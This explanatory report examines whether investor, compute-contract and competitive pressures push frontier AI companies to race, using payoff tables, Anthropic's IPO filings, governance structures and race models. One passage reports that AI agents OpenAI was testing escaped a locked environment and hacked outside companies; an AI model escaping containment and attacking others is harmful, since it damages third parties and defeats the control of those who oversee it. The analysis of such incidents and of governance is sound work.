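# Market incentives for speed and scale in AI, and whether governance can change them

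## The argument and the economics behind it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general AI models of their time. They compete for customers, engineers and money, and a long-standing worry in AI policy is that this competition drives them to build and release models faster than anyone can make those models safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out an early full version of this worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that testing and safety research take time, and that time matters more to a company with rivals close behind it, so competing companies will spend less on safety than a company alone in the field would.

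By late 2026 some heads of the companies were saying much the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability and warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei runs Anthropic, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Critics doubt that such calls can win against the money on the other side, a view that Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported from inside the industry. Their pessimism rests on four claims:

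1. Investors reward speed and scale.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Much of the harm from haste falls on people outside the company.
4. Governments compete too, so no common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) corrects the problem.

The claims depend on one another. If investors were indifferent to speed, a company could slow down and accept falling behind. If a company bore the harm caused by its own haste, its managers would have a selfish reason to be careful. And if governments could agree on a common rule, nobody would fall behind by obeying it.

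### Who gains from speed

Frontier AI companies gain most directly. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of moving first: a company can keep its innovations secret, lock in customers who would find it costly to switch, and secure scarce researchers, data and hardware before others do. Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell the processors on which models train and run, so they get larger orders when companies train on a larger scale. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive argued against a slowdown, saying "Run as fast as you can", a quotation that Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) repeated from The Guardian. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, build data centres to rent out and need growing demand to fill them. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier AI company.

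A share's value depends on the company's expected future earnings, with later earnings marked down more. The discount rate is the size of that markdown per year. At 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 today. When most of a company's expected profit is years away, news of a further delay lowers its share price now. In a public offering, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the market can then revise their price every trading day. Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing offerings at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify them. Outsiders can see much less of a company's finances before it lists. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) points out that US law lets AI companies raise vast sums privately without public filings.

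Customers get better models sooner, and they can switch to other models. Mills mentions the appeal of open-weight models, which anyone can download and can be cheaper to run. Governments hope for growth, military strength and a national lead. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

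In *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü (2026) argues that the companies building the models face the consequences of a failure directly, while chip firms, investors and policymakers focus more on computing investment, growth and national leadership. That would explain why four heads of AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026 while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. Lü also suggests that the leading companies may be protecting their position, since strict safety standards cost a large company less than a small one.

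### What would count against each claim

The claim about investors is the easiest to check, because their judgements show up in prices. It would look weak if share prices held up when companies delayed a model, if companies that had promised restraint raised money on the same terms as the rest, or if the biggest spenders failed to win the most business. On the last point, the opinion column *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". Lü reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pause in the company's plans for a public offering while stressing safety risks. Companies delay offerings for many reasons, so the pause alone proves little about what investors will tolerate.

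A late mover that wins would be evidence against the claim that a company loses ground by slowing alone. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a follower can copy the leader's research at low cost and enters with a clearer view of the market and the regulations, and some of the business research they cite finds that late movers often do better. They present their own argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Anthropic is also a difficult case for the claim. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Yet in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. Either the sacrifices were small or they set the company back less than the claim predicts.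 Nobody outside the company can tell which, since nobody knows what it would have earned otherwise.

The claim about harm to outsiders relies on the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and so does not enter the decider's profit. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. They argue that where there is no liability for harm, companies race because they keep the gains of being first and escape the losses if the product proves dangerous. Delay makes this worse because companies discount future losses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a $1 billion loss ten years away counts as about $390 million in today's decision, and at 20 percent only about $160 million. No company can pay more than it has, so even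 a perfect court system could not make it bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

If careless companies did face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, that would count against this claim. Askell and colleagues think such costs are the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a locked environment in July and hacked at least two outside companies. The harm to those companies supports the claim, but Altman said the breach also forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Externalities can be benefits too. Bryan and Teodoridis stress that inventors capture only part of the value of a breakthrough, so markets may fund too little research as well as rush it. They add that competition may produce models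 that are easier to control, because customers who use AI to write code prefer them.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published safety research is close to a public good, and so is a slowdown. If one company holds back and the danger to everybody falls a little, its rivals share the benefit while that company alone bears the cost. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such goods.

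That leaves the claim about governments. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives two of the usual reasons to expect no common rule: no world authority can enforce one, and AI development is hard to inspect because developers can copy software and train models in secret. Working agreements between rival states would count against the claim, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the Cold War produced some. Signs that the feared rival is not racing would also count against it. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support in China's public rhetoric or investment for the view that it was racing to build human-level AI. The full claim is also a strong one, because it requires fear of foreign competitors to prevent domestic rules as well as treaties, even in a country that is home to several of the leading companies.

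### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what kind of remedy the argument calls for. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented. Only their order matters, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
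| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same numbers for two states racing to build AI.

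Promises do not help here, because A would earn more by racing even if it knew for certain that B would slow down. The payoffs have to change, and any penalty above 1 for racing would change them enough. With a penalty of 2, for example, A would earn 2 instead of 4 by racing alone, and −1 instead of 1 if B also raced, so slowing down would be the better choice in both cases.

Companies that face the same choice year after year can sometimes penalize each other for racing. Suppose two companies each slow down as long as the other does, but race permanently once the other has raced. A company that races first gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Slowing down is the better choice if next year's money counts for at least a third of this year's, and hardly any business discounts the future more steeply than that. But if a company can race undetected for long enough, or if the first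 big lead settles the contest, retaliation comes too late. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid AI progress would bring the situation closer to a game that the companies play only once.

Now change two numbers. Slowing together pays 4 each, perhaps because a shared disaster would ruin both companies, and racing alone pays 3.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
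| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A now gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so it does best by slowing too. If B races, A still does best by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should slow whenever it thinks the chance that B will slow is better than even. The companies can both slow without any penalty for racing if each has good reason to believe the other will slow. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. They argue that states competing over superhuman AI face one, because a race would bring dangers of war and loss of control that outweigh the prize.

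Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which gives each side information about the other, from enforcement, which changes the incentive to cheat. Amodei's first proposal, to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, is a form of verification. It could be enough in the second table, but in the first, the companies would still race even if they could see what each other was doing. Building trust can also create legal problems because it involves companies talking to each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter US companies from working together on safety.

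Writers disagree about which table fits AI. Axios and Lü both describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same dilemma but lower the reward for racing alone, arguing that a lead in AI may not let one state dominate the rest. That argument applies poorly to companies, because a company that races alone can gain market share without dominating the world. The first table therefore looks like the safer assumption for companies, unless their managers come to fear a disaster that would ruin them as well.

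Both tables also assume that the companies would be better off if everyone slowed. This would be false if all the harm fell on outsiders, and the companies would then be content to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game in which both players can do better by being unsafe. In any single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole game, two safe players earn 59 each, and two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Safe play is better for both once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent. Below that, unsafe play is better for both, so they face no dilemma. If outsiders bore all the harm, then, companies would be unlikely to ask for a common rule, and the public would have to impose one against their wishes.

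### Research, release and scale

People who argue about "slowing down" often mean different things. Research speed is how fast a company's best internal model improves. Release speed is how soon a new model reaches customers. Scale is how much the company spends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. The three usually rise together, but a company can change one without changing the others.

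AI companies can hold back a release or slow their research without buying fewer chips. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed how Claude Mythos, a model it had built but not released, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI restrained its research when it paused training after the July break-in. Amodei's call for pacing also concerns research, and he defines pacing as slowing gains in capability without halting training. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accused US executives of hypocrisy because they called for a slowdown while their companies were still adding computing power and preparing share offerings. The charge has some force as a comment on motives, but it treats growth in computing power as if it were research speed.

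*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides a growing supply of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while moving it from capability research delays them. In one version of the model, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51 percent, and the best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages follow from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. The results still show that a company could make catastrophe much less likely by giving up sales, without slowing its capability research.

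Market pressures act unevenly on scale, releases and research. A chipmaker's income depends on scale and hardly at all on what the chips compute. Customers pay for what a company releases. Rivals have most to fear from research they cannot see, so delaying releases alone may do little to reduce the pressure to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model of two competing firms, that a high enough risk of shared disaster can lead both to hold back without any government. In the model, a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes this harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

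## How AI companies are funded, and who can resist investor pressure

Frontier AI companies pay for their models long before they can sell them, so they need a lot of outside funding. Investors' power to push for speed depends on what a company has promised them and who holds the votes. Most AI companies keep these arrangements private, but Anthropic had to disclose its own because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before such a sale, on 26 October and later amended it several times.

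### The funding cycle

The funding cycle begins with compute. Data centres take years to plan, build and connect to power, so AI companies sign contracts for capacity well before they know how much they will need. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power, counting each at its maximum value. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the third largest, for $70.9 billion.

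Anthropic would find it hard to get out of paying much of this money. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable. These include minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the compute. It can leave those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic could avoid such commitments by renting compute at short notice, but that costs more. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and described it as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity under its long contracts.

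Revenue then has to grow to meet the bill. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. If sales stopped growing, a year's revenue would not quite cover the first year's commitments, even before salaries. The commitments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

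Fixed commitments help a company when its sales grow, because they take up a smaller share of revenue. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent of it in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says this is because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already committed to. If revenue fell, those commitments would take up a larger share of it.

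Revenue in turn depends on having a model that customers prefer. Anthropic's quarterly results for 2026 hint at how quickly customers respond. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | profit of $1.0 billion |
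| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | loss of $0.6 billion |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic's 47 percent growth in three months a struggle compared with OpenAI's quarter, though almost any other business would be delighted with it. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several releases, and OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. Some observers also blame the season, and growth would probably have slowed anyway after a quarter in which sales more than doubled. The figures are consistent with the idea that customers follow the best model, but one quarter can't prove it.

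The next round of funding depends on both compute and revenue. Anthropic published the contracts with its main backers alongside its filing, and Rijo (2026) reviewed them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity milestones. The contracts therefore make growth a condition of funding rather than a general expectation, but Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a six-month delay to a model would put the money at risk.

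Amazon and Google sell compute to Anthropic, finance the company and own part of it. Their interests as suppliers and as shareholders may differ. A supplier with a minimum-spending contract gets paid even if Anthropic releases nothing for a year, but shareholders have no such guarantee, and neither does a supplier that hopes to sell more compute after the contract ends.

### What a delay costs

A fixed compute bill makes it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a company owes $60 billion a year for compute and has built a model that would earn $30 billion a year. If it delays the release by six months for more testing, it forgoes $15 billion of revenue and still owes the same amount for compute.

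Suppose also that the company's older models earn $55 billion a year. If the new model goes on sale at the start of the year, revenue is $85 billion and the company has $25 billion left after paying for compute. With the six-month delay it has $10 billion left. If the delay lasts all year, it falls $5 billion short and must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. A company that could cancel part of its compute during the delay would be in a much easier position.

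The example makes delay look somewhat worse than it is, because the company could still use the compute in the meantime. It could shift the compute to safety research, which was very effective at reducing risk in Gan's model, described earlier, or serve more customers with its older models. On the other hand, the example assumes that no customers leave before the new model comes out.

Shareholders would look beyond the year's accounts. Suppose investors value a company at $1.5 trillion and discount future profits by 10 percent a year. If every future profit arrives six months later than they expected, the company is worth about 4.7 percent less, a loss of $70 billion, which is well above the $15 billion of lost revenue. This is a high estimate, since a delay to one model need not delay everything that follows. The fall in value takes no cash from the company, but it matters when the company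 wants to sell more shares or pays its staff in shares.

### Borrowing

Some of the money comes from lenders, who don't share in the gains if a company does better than expected. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry interest of 9 percent a year, rising to 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9 percent, such a debt doubles in just under eight years, so the arrangement saves Anthropic cash now but relies on much higher revenue later.

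The largest cloud companies also borrow to build the data centres that AI companies rent. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The article covered a Bank of England warning that the borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

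Anthropic's dealings with Google are an example of circular financing. Google invests in Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Some of Google's money can therefore return to it as revenue, which helps justify building more data centres. This is a fairly normal way to finance a growing customer, but the customer, supplier and lender are all counting on the same future sales, so a shortfall at one can spread to the others.

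Debt makes a slowdown harder because companies must pay bondholders on the agreed date, whereas shareholders might accept a year's delay for a better and safer product. If all the leading companies slowed down together, some data centre owners might have no tenants but still owe interest. Governments would then have to consider financial stability as well as AI safety. That could be a reason to slow down early, since the losses from a halt grow as companies borrow more.

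### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the company has far more cash than its losses suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that $72.4 billion of that came from non-cash accounting charges. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. When its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

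Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure. Mowshowitz calls it profitable and points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. By the stricter measure of operating profit, it lost $693 million in that half and another $567 million in the third quarter. The third-quarter loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. Anthropic seems to be close to break-even while growing very fast, which is unusual for a company at this stage and gives its managers more freedom to resist investor pressure than a heavy loss would.

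Anthropic's position on slowing down in the filing is more limited than Amodei's public call for pacing might suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of the proposal has to apply across the industry. This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, in which slowing alone is the worst choice. Anthropic was also telling prospective shareholders that it did not plan to fall behind on principle.

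Anthropic was equally direct about using AI to speed up its own research. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train their successors. The essay reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. It also warns that AI capable of fully building its own successor might increase the risk of humans losing control. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing makes closing the loop the core of Anthropic's business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

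In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it will respond. The threshold concerns dramatically faster progress caused by AI, and reaching it would bring extra safety rules into force. Investors therefore learned within a few days that the company expected to grow by accelerating its research, and that this acceleration might soon require it to take more precautions. Nobody yet knows whether growth or precautions would take priority if the two conflicted.

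Anthropic disclosed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its risk factors, the section of a filing where a company tells buyers what could go wrong, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because a shareholder who loses money can sue over one they left out. Mowshowitz found the warnings brief and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

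### The public offering

Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but the final price was $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That beat the record of $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had set in June. On 19 November, their first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, a gain of 17 percent. US share indexes sank to seven-month lows at the same time, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

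Estimates of Anthropic's value on its first day of public trading vary, probably because they include different shares. The lowest is $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and a higher one is $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*).

Anthropic's founders and employees own a good deal of the company. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and plans to give away 80 percent of that. Inquisitr puts the founders' pledges at $112 billion. Anthropic also put 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund. Together, the fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts could provide $156 billion. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, which leaves about $86 billion to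 come from the pledges and matching gifts. Existing shareholders accounted for less than 3 percent of the shares on sale in the 17 November version of the offering.

OpenAI, by contrast, is staying private for now, since Altman put its own offering on hold. This means public investors don't reprice its shares every day. But staying private doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes for compute, which is more than Anthropic owes by AIStockWire's count, and it leaves the company reliant on private investors. It also gives the public less information. AIStockWire could find no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, because the company has no public filing of its own.

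### How much of the pressure is real

The funding cycle explains why managers might feel pressed to hurry, but Anthropic's finances suggest that they still have some choice.

With the proceeds of the offering, Anthropic had around $210 billion in cash. That would cover its compute commitments for a little over two years even if it sold nothing and had no other costs. Because it would keep selling its existing models, a six-month delay like the one in the example would hurt its growth but hardly threaten its survival. A company in this position cannot plausibly claim that its creditors force it to release a model next month, though smaller companies with less cash might be able to.

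Investors gave Anthropic $81 billion because they expected it to spend the money on growth, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need even more compute than it has already contracted for. Anthropic could use its reserves to cover a long delay, but its investors would still expect growth, and it would have to return to them later having grown more slowly.

Shareholders who dislike a company's strategy can normally vote out its directors, but founder control weakens this power. Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google mainly hold another class of shares, which has no vote except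 where the law requires one.

Public shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to keep employees who own shares. Suppliers and lenders do not need votes because their power comes from contracts. Anthropic's founders could ignore angry shareholders at a meeting, but they could not use their votes to get out of $441.7 billion of non-cancelable compute contracts. The founders chose to sign those contracts, so the strongest financial pressure on the company today is partly the result of its own earlier decisions about how fast to grow.

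The success of the offering is harder to interpret. Investors paid more than the expected price for a company that had warned of catastrophe and whose chief executive had called for a slowdown. Before he rang the opening bell, Amodei spoke of the difference it would make to be "obsessed with safety". This weighs against the idea that investors punish any mention of caution. But the company had also told investors that it would not slow down alone and that it planned to use AI to speed up its research. They may have judged that the warnings would not cost them money. A later section discusses a better test, which is how share prices moved when executives called for a slowdown.

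Accepting shares with so little power also didn't show that the buyers had much tolerance for safety. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that since 1980 shares in such companies have beaten comparable ones by about 19 percentage points over the first three years. Investors have learned to accept founders who keep control, usually in the hope that the founders will pursue growth.

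Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of the claim about investors. Companies can make much more money by moving fast, and delay is expensive, but this does not force a company as rich as Anthropic, whose founders control the shareholder vote, to hurry. Much therefore depends on the founders' own interests, which are mixed. Even after giving away 80 percent, each would keep shares worth about $4 billion at the offering price. They also believe that being among the leaders is how they can influence the technology, so they have a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors.

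### What a company's charter can do

A company's charter sets out its purpose and who controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

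In practice this duty protects cautious directors more than it restrains hasty ones. A shareholder who sued Anthropic over a delayed model would have to overcome a charter that expressly allows directors to give up profit for safety. The charter adds only modest protection, because US courts rarely overrule directors, even in ordinary companies, who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. If directors rushed out a dangerous model, few people could challenge them. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public, whom the company's public purpose is meant to serve, cannot sue on this ground.

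Anthropic has therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 its members were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

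The trust acts through the directors it picks. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do receive advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives their directors a chance to object. So the trust could not itself stop the release of a model, but it could replace directors who refused to do so.

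The trust has been slow to use even this power. In early October 2026, it was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats. A LessWrong post by the user loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), pointed out that one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, whose management the trust was meant to check, had the deciding vote in a tie.

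Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company's founders and employees can also overrule its trust if they act together. The founders would use their Class F share. The employees would use a special class of stock, which carries votes on only a few matters and which they lose if they join a competitor. The filing included the trust agreement, which had not been published before. Nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in early October, allowed shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and loops had guessed that the mechanism was in the agreement.

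This arrangement keeps outside investors from dissolving the trust and leaves that power with insiders. Anthropic's employees may well care more about safety than the average shareholder does, and many have pledged part of their wealth to charity, so they gain less personally from a high share price. But they still own shares, and a charity that receives shares also benefits when the price rises. If the trust tried to hold back a very profitable model against the founders' wishes, people with a large financial interest in the outcome would decide whether to keep the trust.

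The founders' power has limits too. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees has had a career in AI safety, although Anthropic says the trust's expertise includes that field.

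OpenAI took a different route to a similar legal form. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited how much investors could earn. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its right to appoint the corporation's directors and received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent. As part of the deal, OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which greatly increased the costs its revenue has to cover.

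The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, let the plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On paper, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and public officials have some power to enforce them. Their weakness is that the foundation owns a huge stake in the company it oversees and wants to spend the proceeds on good causes.

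OpenAI's history gives the best reason to doubt that formal control is enough to resist investor pressure. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. The board had the votes it needed, but without the engineers or the computing power it controlled very little.

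Legal scholars are now asking whether Anthropic's design would do better. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed it as an experiment in corporate governance. Anthropic shares the weaknesses that Delaware law and the 2023 episode expose. Hardly anyone outside the company can enforce its public purpose, and the trust depends on the cooperation of people it is supposed to check.

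Anthropic replies that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and that the public can judge the results. Daniela Amodei, its president, writes in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, with comments from the trust, while Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders only every two years. The company still chooses its own measures of success and assesses itself against them. One of its goals is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law", which suggests that Anthropic does not expect charters like its own to be enough.

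## Why one company gains little by slowing down alone

A company as rich as Anthropic could afford a six-month delay, but the delay would do little for safety if its rivals carried on at full speed. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races. The models leave out too much for their numbers to serve as forecasts, but they show how much a company might lose by slowing alone and which assumptions that loss depends on.

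### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes an early model of an AI race. Each team's skill at building AI is set by luck, and the team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

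In the model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth an amount that depends on a team's "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At the highest enmity, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with the highest enmity, meaning each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody knows anyone's skill, even their own. A win is worth the team's safety level, which is the chance that winning doesn't cause a disaster. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, but also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth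 of the time anyway, so each has less to lose by taking risks. The balance falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

In the same example, if one team takes complete precautions while the other stays at a precaution level of 0.5, the careful team wins one race in eight instead of one in two. Its expected payoff halves, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. If both teams took complete precautions, there would be no disasters, and each team's expected payoff would be twice what it is when both stay at 0.5.

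Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case where enmity is still at its highest and skill varies between 0 and 2, so that skill matters more than risk-taking.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

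The race is more dangerous here when teams know how skilled they are. A team that knows it has little skill also knows it is unlikely to win unless it cuts corners. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it has to take risks if the second team is close. When there is less enmity between teams, making everyone's skill public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about skill than in either of those cases.

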